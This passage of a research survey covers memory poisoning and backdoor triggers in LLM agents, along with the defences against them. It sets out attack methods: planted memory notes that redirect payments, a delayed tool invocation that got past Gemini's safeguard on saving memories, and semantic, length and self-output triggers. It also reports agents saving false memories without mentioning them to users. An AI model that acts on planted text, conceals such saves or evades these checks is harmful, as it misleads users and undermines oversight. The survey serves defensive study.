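*MemPoison* adds a fixed phrase to this kind of search. A later question that contains the phrase gets a vector close to the planted note's, even if the question is about something else. The attacker can plant the note by chatting with an agent whose memory several people share, or by putting text in a document that the victim's agent reads, without access to the model's training or the memory database. The attacker prepares the phrase on their own computer with an embedding model that can differ from the victim's, although the attack transferred less well to some embedding models than to others.

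Memory systems that summarise their input make this difficult. They may drop the phrase as noise, store it apart from the false content, or reword it so that it no longer matches. The researchers tested their attack on personal, medical and financial assistants. Each assistant had 2,000 ordinary memories, and the researchers tried once to plant a false one. The table shows, in the same order, the percentage of questions containing the phrase for which each assistant followed the false memory. LangMem is the memory component of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

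| Memory system | Attack adapted to summarising | Same phrase, not adapted | False content without a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document store | 99 / 94 / 92 | 91 / 48 / 65 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| A-MEM | 89 / 90 / 90 | 10 / 18 / 18 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| LangMem | 83 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mem0 | 95 / 94 / 91 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The last column is zero even though the systems stored the false content in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts. Without the phrase, the false note was never the closest match to any test question.

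Later summarising damaged the user's own memories more than the poisoned ones. After 40 rounds of ordinary dialogue, during which the system merged its memories, the attack still worked 92 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent after ten rounds. Over the same period, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93 to 81 per cent.

These rates count only questions that contain the phrase. It has to come from the attacker or from an outside document that the user asks about, and the main tests don't measure how often that would happen. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stayed within four points of the clean agent's. This is only indirect evidence that the poison stays dormant on those questions, because an agent can retrieve an irrelevant false note and still answer correctly.

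The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Newer models were nearly as vulnerable when they only answered from memory; Claude Opus 4.6 followed the false note 88 per cent of the time. But in Hermes Agent, an open-source product where the model also decides what to save, Opus stored the note in 20 per cent of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12 per cent. The attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 in the same product. *Hidden in Memory* found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6 as in Opus.

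### Whether a topical match is a trigger

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "trigger". *MemPoison* describes some earlier attacks on memory as "trigger-free", although their poison still has to be retrieved before it has any effect. Qin and colleagues use the word much more broadly. They treat ordinary factual recall as a trigger problem, with Mars as the hidden condition that leads a model to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons.

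The objection to using "trigger" this broadly is that it makes every topic a trigger. A user's true preference for trains also comes up when the conversation turns to travel, but nobody would say that travel triggers it. The topic also isn't secret, and the attacker can't stop other people from raising it, so calling it a trigger overstates the attacker's control.

An attacker who plants a note with false bank details knows it will matter only when someone pays the supplier, and may word it for that moment. For the user, the result is the same as with a code word, since the assistant behaves normally for weeks and then gives a wrong account number. It is therefore reasonable to call the topic of payment a semantic trigger when somebody planted the note, as long as the term doesn't imply a hidden mechanism. "Backdoor" fits less well, because the false note comes up for the same reason a true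 one would.

The word "trigger" can affect what defenders look for. Someone who expects a trigger to be an odd phrase could search the memory store for one, find nothing, and leave false bank details in place.

### When the model checks the condition

An attacker can use planted text to instruct the model, in plain language, to act only if a certain thing happens. The model then checks the condition by reading the conversation. The attacker needs no access to training, and the condition can be anything the model can recognise. In Wang, Jha and Lin's test of ChatGPT apps, the condition was a hotel request.

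The security researcher Johann Rehberger has studied a version that he calls delayed tool invocation. Gemini generally won't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it is processing untrusted material. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, describes a way around this. Text hidden in a document led Gemini to include a conditional instruction in its summary of the document. When the user then gave one of a few everyday replies, the condition was met and Gemini saved false personal details, apparently because it treated the action as something the user wanted. Chang and colleagues' Copilot example works similarly.

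The condition here mainly delays the action until a later turn, when the latest message comes from the user and the safeguard no longer applies. It does little to hide the attack. An earlier post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, compares the underlying weakness to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low. He accepted that the attack might be rare but argued that it could still seriously affect an individual. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch the attack. According to Techzine, Google had responded to earlier attacks by restricting the links through which data could leak, without addressing delayed tool use. Rehberger's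 post demonstrates that the attack worked but gives no success rate.

### When training has built the condition in

A backdoor in the weights needs no planted instruction in the context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as

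$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input, $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ is the model's normal behaviour and $p^{t}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. For a semantic trigger, "$T\in x$" has to mean that the input satisfies a condition, since there is no single string to find.

A model trained to respond to a trigger is a case of data poisoning, but the trigger still arrives through the context, and it may be harmless to any other model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's city, network address, language or formal tone as triggers. The researchers had their models report when they recognised a trigger, so that recognition could be measured separately from the harmful action. A model that stops acting on a trigger may therefore still recognise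 it.

The first backdoors in language models mostly relied on particular words or characters. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) attributes the later move towards triggers based on meaning to the fact that inserted words can look out of place. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) tried to solve this problem with lookalike characters and fluent machine-written sentences, and reported attack success rates of at least 97 per cent in toxic comment detection and about 91 per cent in question answering. In the same year, Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as a trigger. Qin and colleagues used meaning, training versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about fruit, to prompts that combined fruit with snow sports, or to prophetic-sounding talk of astrology. The models gave the fixed reply to 91 to 96 per cent of prompts that met the condition and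 to at most 1 per cent of the others.

Words, syntax and meaning can each work well as triggers, but these rates come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which is most reliable. Backdoors can also respond to more unusual conditions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model and another whose trigger is split into pieces across a conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists backdoors that build up gradually.

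A model with altered weights may detect a triggering condition using components it had before the alteration. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models in which a trigger switches the language of the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 33 to 43 per cent of the attention heads that either responded to a trigger or handled the corresponding language did both. Information about the trigger formed in the early layers.

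### A trigger in the model's own answer

The trigger can come from the model's own output rather than from the user or a document. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to drop their safety refusals once a certain ordinary word had appeared in their previous answer. Without using the word in either message, the user first asks a harmless question that tends to bring it up, then makes a harmful request.

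For this attack, the attacker has to slip examples into the model's fine-tuning data, and 5 per cent of a set of 1,000 was enough. The table shows the results at that level. The last column, added here, is the product of the other two.

| Model | Word appeared in the first answer | Harmful request then succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 100% | 51% |
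| Gemma 7B | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 84% | 31% |

Zhang and colleagues report the middle column of results as the attack success rate. They argue that it is close to the rate for the whole attack because they deliberately used first questions that often failed to bring up the word, and better questions brought it up almost every time. That is reasonable if the attacker is also the user and can choose the question, but it provides little evidence about conversations that other people start.

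The models refused most harmful requests when the word was missing, but the refusal rate varied. At the same 5 per cent level, Gemma refused 99 per cent of them after an ordinary conversation and 83 per cent after a question that was meant to bring up the word but didn't. Gemma may have partly learned to respond to the subject of the conversation as well as to the word.

The researchers compared pairs of Llama 2 conversations that differed by one word in the model's earlier answer. The trigger word weakened an internal signal associated with refusal in 95 of 100 pairs, but the signal's average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9. The researchers didn't test whether restoring the signal would bring back refusals, so its link to the attack remains a correlation. All the conversations had two turns, so it is unclear how long the word's effect would last in a longer one.

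### Length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input rather than its words or meaning. A language model needs information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this information also reveals how long the text is. The attacker again needs a way to add poisoned examples to the training data, but doesn't need to control the training itself.

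In the main tests, models sorted news stories by topic, and the attacker wanted them to choose a fixed wrong topic. The backdoor was set to respond to inputs of one exact length, a range of lengths, or any length above a threshold. Across four open models, it worked for at least 96 per cent of inputs of the right length. With only 90 poisoned examples, it worked for 91 per cent on average. A clean model picks the attacker's topic about a quarter of the time anyway, so the effect is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

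A further experiment showed that the backdoor depended on the distances between the tokens the model attends to, not on the physical length of the input. The team took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to trigger a backdoor with a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and the model gave the attacker's topic 24 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 82 per cent, and tripling it raised the rate to 100 per cent. Adding blank tokens that the model ignores also had no effect.

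A semantic trigger only goes off if somebody raises the right subject, but a conversation gets longer whatever its subject, so a length trigger can go off without the attacker or the user doing anything unusual. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that called a tool to send out the conversation once it had grown long enough, though they call this a proof of concept and don't claim it works reliably. The threshold in the spacing experiment was also so low that most real conversations would pass it in the first exchange or two.

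### Firing reliably and staying dormant

An attacker wants the effect to appear whenever the condition holds and never at other times. These aims conflict, because a loose condition causes accidents and a strict one is easy to miss. Let $r$ be the share of conversations that meet the condition, $f$ the probability that the effect appears in them, and $g$ the probability that it appears in the others. The share of all firings that are accidental is

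$$\frac{(1-r)\,g}{r f+(1-r)\,g}$$

Take the rates for Qin and colleagues' fruit backdoor, with $f=0.91$ and $g=0.01$, and suppose that the condition arises in one conversation in 1,000. About 92 per cent of firings would then be accidents. Accidents also expose the backdoor. A tester who tried 500 ordinary prompts would have a 61 per cent chance of never meeting the condition, but less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing no accidental firing. (Qin and colleagues measured $g$ on only 100 prompts, so the true rate could be well above or below 1 per cent.)

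Trained backdoors often respond to a wider range of inputs than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that completely different trigger words could also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered.

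Inputs slightly longer or shorter than the target could also set off the length trigger, probably because the model represents neighbouring positions similarly. Training on more harmless examples near the boundary reduced these false activations but also made the backdoor less reliable at the right length. The exact-length trigger was also easier to disrupt than the threshold. When the team mixed in 100 correctly labelled examples of the trigger length, the success rate fell to 78 per cent for the exact-length trigger and 95 per cent for the threshold.

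Zhang and colleagues needed a word rare enough that it wouldn't come up by accident, yet common enough for a model to use naturally. They chose one that appeared in fewer than 0.2 per cent of exchanges in each of three large collections of conversations.

Text planted in the context involves a similar compromise. Rehberger's condition covered replies that most users would give, so it was likely to be met almost at once. A planted note about one supplier may go untriggered for months, and other notes can displace it in the meantime, as the similarity example showed.

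### Recovering a hidden trigger

Since a tester is unlikely to find a strict trigger by chance, researchers have tried to extract triggers from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations repeat training examples, including poisoned ones. It then looks for strings that keep recurring and scores each candidate $x$ by placing it before a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

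$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when attention from the prompt to the candidate is weak, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output probabilities become unusually concentrated, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each signal. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

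The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile reply, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Loose triggers made detection easier, because a partial reconstruction of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could prevent this by training a stricter trigger. The final step used separate tests for fixed replies and insecure code, so users still have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to test for.

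A semantic trigger is harder to recover than a fixed string because it can take a different form in every poisoned example, so there may be no single string that recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the trigger, and that text wouldn't have set it off. The test used short samples and only one way of generating them, so it was less thorough than the full scanner.

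Qin and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its cause, so they looked for concepts inside the model that would produce it. In a blind test, one researcher built the astrology backdoor and another worked out the trigger from the fixed reply alone. The methods failed on more realistic cases, including a model given invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. Starting from the model's warning about bananas, the team could not recover the connection to peanuts. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

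None of this carries over directly to a trigger that exists only in the context. A planted note doesn't change the weights, so a scan of the model's files would give the same result before and after the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar doubt about detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. These detectors have worked very well on known backdoored models, but something planted in the context after release may not produce the same signs.

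An investigator might still be able to use parts of the method, such as removing one passage at a time from the context and checking how much the answer changes, which is close to what $L_{\text{div}}$ measures. But useful passages change answers too, and the supplier's real bank details would score as highly as false ones. Unlike someone scanning weights, an investigator who can open the memory store can read the planted note as text. They can also run likely questions against the store to see which ones retrieve the note, though that won't show whether it is true.

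## Defences and how well they have held up

Developers can add checks at several points between an agent receiving a stranger's document and acting on it. The software can mark the text when it arrives, screen it before saving it, record where it came from, screen it again on retrieval, or restrict what the agent may do after reading it. A user can also abandon a bad context and start again. Each measure covers only part of this process, and many check only for commands, so they miss false statements.

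The results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a fixed test, researchers add a defence and run the same attack as before. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and revises the payload to get past it. A defence may do well in a fixed test only because the payload was not designed to get past it.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking, also called spotlighting, wraps outside text in tags that label it as untrusted. The system prompt lists what the model may not do with tagged text. Prompt hardening adds similar rules without the tags. Neither method examines the content, and both rely on the model to follow the rules.

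*Hidden in Memory* tested four versions of a prompt defence against attempts to plant a false memory. The first gave the assistant plain rules against saving memories based on injected text. The second used optimised rules, which software called GEPA had repeatedly reworded against evasive attacks. The third used tags with a strict reminder, and the fourth combined tags with the plain rules. The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, in which they repeated their payload search with access to the defended prompt format.

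The table gives the percentage of 500 behaviour goals that each model saved using its own memory tool. The first figure in each pair is for the fixed attack and the second for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Plain rules | Optimised rules | Marking | Marking and plain rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
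| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Optimised rules were much less effective against the adaptive attack than against the original one. On Kimi K2.6 they cut the rate from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but the adaptive attack raised it again to 64.6. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.4 to 25.2 per cent (the figure in the paper's results table; its discussion gives 21.8). Marking kept Kimi below 5 per cent under both attacks but left GPT-5.4 at 84.0 per cent under the adaptive one. Optimised rules and marking each did well on a model where the other failed, so using them together would be a natural next test. The combination in the last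 column used the plain rules, not the optimised ones.

Action goals followed a similar pattern at lower rates. The adaptive attack raised Kimi's rate under optimised rules from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent. With marking and plain rules, DeepSeek's rate was 28.0 per cent under the fixed attack and 14.5 per cent under the adaptive one.

In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so the search sometimes failed to find the best payload. A real attacker could use the fixed attack's payload instead, so the higher figure in each pair is the better guide to the risk. Where a payload had no successes in 500 attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent, but a better payload might still succeed.

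A model's low rate can depend heavily on the attack and the set-up. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 per cent of the action memories, even without a defence. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers trained a model to write hostile emails, rewarding those that led a copy of a personal agent to save a false memory without mentioning it in the reply. On 56 new cases, the full attack worked in 71.4 per cent of background runs against a Claude Code agent using Sonnet 4.6. Each run started with the email already in an inbox the agent read, so the email never had to pass a spam filter.

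Marking and hardening take little computing time. *Hidden in Memory* found that models could still save a memory under both kinds of rules when a user directly asked. That finding doesn't cover a user who wants the assistant to remember the deadlines in an attached contract. A strict ban on saving anything from tagged text would prevent this. Marking also misses text that arrives through a trusted channel. The links that Microsoft found on company websites placed their prompt where the user normally types, so no tag would have surrounded it.

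### Scanning documents and reading internal states

A scanner is a separate model that reads each document first and tries to find and remove any payload. The best scanner in *Hidden in Memory*, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating payloads. Scanning requires an extra model run for every document.

Scanners can do much worse when the payload doesn't sound like an order. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent AI office assistants hostile emails and calendar invitations in two styles. Directive payloads used authoritative language, such as an order to copy an outside address on all client emails. Descriptive payloads were polite requests or false statements, such as a claim that a colleague's email address had changed. DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect prompt injection, caught none of either kind. PromptArmor, which asks a language model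 to look for injections, caught 85 per cent of the directive payloads but only 6 per cent of the descriptive ones when run on GPT-5.4-mini.

An activation probe detects poisoned documents using the target model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads. Researchers average these over the document and train a small classifier on the averages to separate clean documents from poisoned ones. They report its performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

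In *Hidden in Memory*, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to pass 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers. The probes transferred poorly between models. When the researchers reduced each model's activations to their main directions of variation and applied one model's probe to another, the score fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's, a method called Procrustes alignment, raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs. Probes trained on the target model itself reached 0.77 to 0.88 in the same comparison, so alignment recovered most of the signal that this simpler set-up could detect.

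A provider that can see its model's activations has little reason to reuse an existing probe, because training a new one takes little compute. A company that uses the model through an ordinary interface usually can't see the activations.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose clean and poisoned documents both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that catches 88 per cent of poisoned documents would also flag 12 per cent of clean ones. If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, the probe would raise about 136 false alarms for every real detection. The main results also don't include a payload designed to evade the probe, so they belong with the fixed tests.

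### Deciding what to save

A system can check whether text should be stored before saving it to memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes classifiers that look for prompt injection before Microsoft 365 saves a memory. The check must be part of the memory system to be effective. *Hidden in Memory* points out that products such as Mem0 extract memories in a separate process after the conversation, when the hostile text has already entered the pipeline.

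Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that has three levels of strictness. At the first level, a language model decides whether a candidate memory would be useful in future. At the second, the model gives it four scores between 0 and 1, for utility $u$, trustworthiness $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$. Ordinary code combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

The system saves a memory if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6. The guide for scoring type lists 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Origin is scored 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for an internal message, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown source.

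These rules can still let the system save false information from an untrusted source. If an untrusted email gives false bank details for a supplier, and the model classifies them as an essential fact with low trust, then $U = 0.6$ and $V = 0$, so the system saves them. An instruction from a client has a vulnerability of only 0.5 and also passes if it seems useful. If the model follows the guide exactly, the vulnerability score excludes only instructions from untrusted or unknown senders and workflows from unknown senders.

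The third level uses seven scores. It rejects a memory at once if the first, which measures whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, falls below 0.6. Otherwise it combines the rest as

$$F = 0.6\cdot\frac{s_2+s_3}{2} + 0.4\cdot\frac{s_4+s_5+s_6+s_7}{4}$$

and rejects anything below 0.4. Here $s_2$ covers sensitive data and $s_3$ the source. The other four cover contradictions with existing memories, whether the text gives instructions, whether anyone could verify it, and whether saving it has a clear purpose. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This level would probably stop the false bank details. It might also stop a real change of bank details, because an honest supplier's email looks much the same.

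The tests used 16 attack scenarios, each repeated five times, with five memory systems. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B or one of three larger models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Without a defence, the systems stored about 98 per cent of the payloads, and the agents' later behaviour changed in about 60 per cent of cases. A-MAC, an earlier filter that judges only usefulness, still let in 84 per cent. With AM-Sentry's second level, GPT-5.4-mini let in at least 71 per cent in every memory system. The third level reduced the average to 15 per cent for the three larger models, but Llama let in 77 per cent, apparently because it was less able to apply that level's long checklist.

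Usefulness fell only slightly in this test. The team gave each agent a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then asked it to recall facts and carry out tasks. Some events legitimately updated earlier ones, for example by extending a deadline. With the strictest level or the retrieval screen described below, a measure of how closely answers matched the reference fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the A-Mem system. Llama was again an exception, because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately at the first level. AM-Sentry needs extra model calls for each candidate memory, and five simulated days are a short test for a memory meant to last months.

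All of these results are against fixed attacks, as Torres and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. An attacker who knew the second level's rules could lower the vulnerability score to zero by presenting an instruction as a fact, if the model accepted that description.

Even a careful judge can miss harm that isn't present in any single entry. *MemPoison* reports that checks made when records are saved let in ones that look harmless and become harmful only when the system retrieves them together or a trigger appears. For example, a note that one company owns another and a rule to pay the parent company could each pass the check, but together they redirect a payment.

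An attacker can also corrupt a defence's own memory. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes new policies for itself after observing attacks. The attacker uses a genuine attack to make the defence write a bad policy, without editing the stored policies. The bad policy still blocks that attack, but it also causes a lasting failure of availability, in which the agent can no longer do work it should do.

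### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance records let a system treat a user's own statement differently from a line in a stranger's email, even when the words are identical. AM-Sentry's origin score is a simple version of this. In an interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler of Cisco recommends that companies manage an agent's memory as strictly as passwords and identities, by tracking origins, setting expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation. The interview includes no test results for this advice.

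Merging memory entries makes their provenance hard to maintain. If a system combines a user's statement with a sentence from a web page, the new entry has two origins. Assigning it the higher of the two trust levels would produce the trust laundering that Habler warns about. The lower level is safer, but the store soon fills with entries that the agent is not allowed to rely on. As a hypothetical example, if 20 per cent of entries come from outside and the system merges five at random, the merged entry has a 67 per cent chance ($1 - 0.8^5$) of including outside text. Keeping entries separate avoids the problem but gives up much of the benefit of summarising.

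Provenance, like a role label, doesn't show whether a statement is true. Torres and colleagues include employees, contractors and business partners among their possible attackers, and a false statement from a coworker would carry an accurate and fairly trusted label.

Provenance records could be more useful after an attack than during one. If an operator learns that an email was hostile, the records show which memories came from it. Deleting those memories isn't always enough, because poison can spread to entries written in later sessions, as Yang and colleagues found. To find those entries, the system would also have to record which old memories were in the context when it wrote each new one.

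### Screening what is retrieved

A second screen can check memories just before they enter the context. Unlike a screen applied when memories are saved, it can compare them with the user's current request. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen removes a memory if it is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, gives directions that don't come from a trusted source, or makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

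With the strictest saving policy and this screen together, attacks succeeded on average less than 12 per cent of the time against each of the larger models and 20 per cent against Llama. It is hard to tell how much the screen contributed, because the 15 and 77 per cent for saving alone count payloads that entered memory, while the combined figures count attacks that changed the agent's behaviour. Many stored payloads would have failed to do that even without the screen. The screen did make the two weaker saving policies perform about equally well, which suggests that it caught much of what they had let in. These tests also used fixed attacks.

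A screen can also measure how a memory affects the agent's behaviour. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to detect drift by estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in that behaviour. The direct method is to remove one memory, run the task again and compare the results. This takes one extra run for each retrieved memory, so an agent that retrieves 20 memories would do about 21 times the work. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) also propose a diagnostic at retrieval, meant to detect risk from memory before the model generates its answer.

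Removing one memory at a time can also fail when the store holds copies. If the system retrieves both the original false note and a later entry that repeats it, removing either one leaves the other. The behaviour doesn't change, so both notes appear harmless. Yang and colleagues found that the A-MEM system often retrieved an original and a copy together, so this could happen in practice. Removing groups of memories would solve the problem, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of memories.

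Other methods applied earlier in a document's path to the model can also serve as defences. The retrieval gate that Ghaffari and colleagues tested limits the number of competing passages, and the steering method based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule trains a model to judge passages before it answers. However, a gate that ranks passages by similarity will favour poison that closely matches the question.

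### Limiting the loss from a bad context

Some harmful text will get past any screen, so another approach tries to limit how much that text can worsen an answer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's answer without supplied context as a baseline. It builds on an earlier finding that when a prompt contains misleading examples, a model's accuracy can peak at a middle layer and then fall in later ones.

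Their method takes a provisional answer from successive layers and stops as soon as the model's confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer is confident enough, the model answers again without the context. To choose the threshold, they compare the two answers on a set of test questions:

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

Here $\ell$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one in a simple classification task. The difference is therefore 1 when the context changes a correct answer to a wrong one, −1 when it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test looks for a threshold at which the average difference stays below a chosen limit $\epsilon$. The procedure requires losses between 0 and 1, so Wynn and colleagues rescale both the difference and the limit by adding 1 and halving.

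The average difference can be small even when the context does a good deal of harm. If the context spoils 10 answers in 100 and repairs 10 others, the average is zero, which satisfies any positive limit. Earlier work counted a repaired answer as zero, which would make the average 0.10, above a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues deliberately count the gains, because ignoring them makes the method too cautious to benefit from good context. The older calculation is more informative for a user who cares mainly about the spoiled answers.

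The tests covered eight classification tasks on four Llama models and one reading task on T5-Large, an older and smaller model. The average loss stayed within the chosen limit throughout. On the classification tasks, with a limit of 0.05, the method used 53 per cent fewer layers than the version that ignored gains, so it can save computing time. But it needs access to the model's layers, and it had to be prevented from exiting in the first half of them, where models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

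In the reading task, the model fell back to answering without context on 3.0 per cent of questions with misleading passages and 0.9 per cent of those with helpful ones. When it did so on questions with misleading passages, the answer without context was better 71 per cent of the time. The fallback was therefore fairly well targeted but very rarely used.

The guarantee depends on new questions and contexts resembling those used to set the threshold. An attacker can break that condition by writing something different, and Wynn and colleagues say the method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts. The baseline also helps little when the user needs information that only the context contains. For example, without the lease, the tenant's assistant has no good way to know her notice period.

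### Limiting what the agent may do

An isolation design keeps outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. One model can plan the task from the user's request alone, while another reads the documents without access to any tools and returns only the values the plan needs, such as a date or an amount. A sentence in an email could then change a value but couldn't add a payment to the plan.

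A boundary between a model and untrusted text works only if instructions can't pass through it. *Hidden in Memory* gives partial evidence for this, using a separate memory manager that never saw the document. With GPT-5.5, about half as many false action memories got through as when the model saved its own memories, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro the number hardly fell, because the payload could still influence the reply that the manager read. A free-text reply can carry much more information than a date or an amount.

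The boundary between trusted and untrusted text can also weaken over time. Gemini restricted sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted material, so Rehberger's attack was designed to take effect on the user's next message. Text stored in memory can take effect much later. As Chang and colleagues argued about saved preferences, text that enters as untrusted may later be treated as trusted guidance, so an isolated planner also needs a memory that outside text can't write to.

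Isolation reduces an agent's usefulness most when a document is supposed to determine what the agent does. For example, a user may ask it to follow a set-up guide or do whatever a customer's email requires. A planner that can't see the text has to ask the user, refuse, or choose from pre-approved actions. Isolation also doesn't catch false values. If the plan is to pay a supplier and the reader returns the wrong bank account number, the agent makes an authorised payment to the wrong account.

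A limit on what the payment tool can do can catch a false account number. The tool could accept only accounts on an approved list, or require a person to confirm a new account by telephone. The check doesn't depend on how the false number got into the context, so it is useful against poison that no text filter would recognise. It causes the user some delay, and an approved list works only if it is accurate.

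Confirmation helps little if the person sees only the agent's description of what it has done. The Hacker News reports that the emails in the MemGhost study led agents to save false notes without mentioning them in their visible replies. The attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see the reply, and agents running on a schedule often sent no reply. A useful confirmation would therefore have to come from the software that performs the action and show the exact note or payment.

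### Why checks on single steps miss slow drift

Many of these defences judge one document, memory or action at a time. A study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences examined what such checks miss. One of its two researchers, an assistant professor at the University of Regina, described it in a Conversation article republished by Stuff. The other is Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

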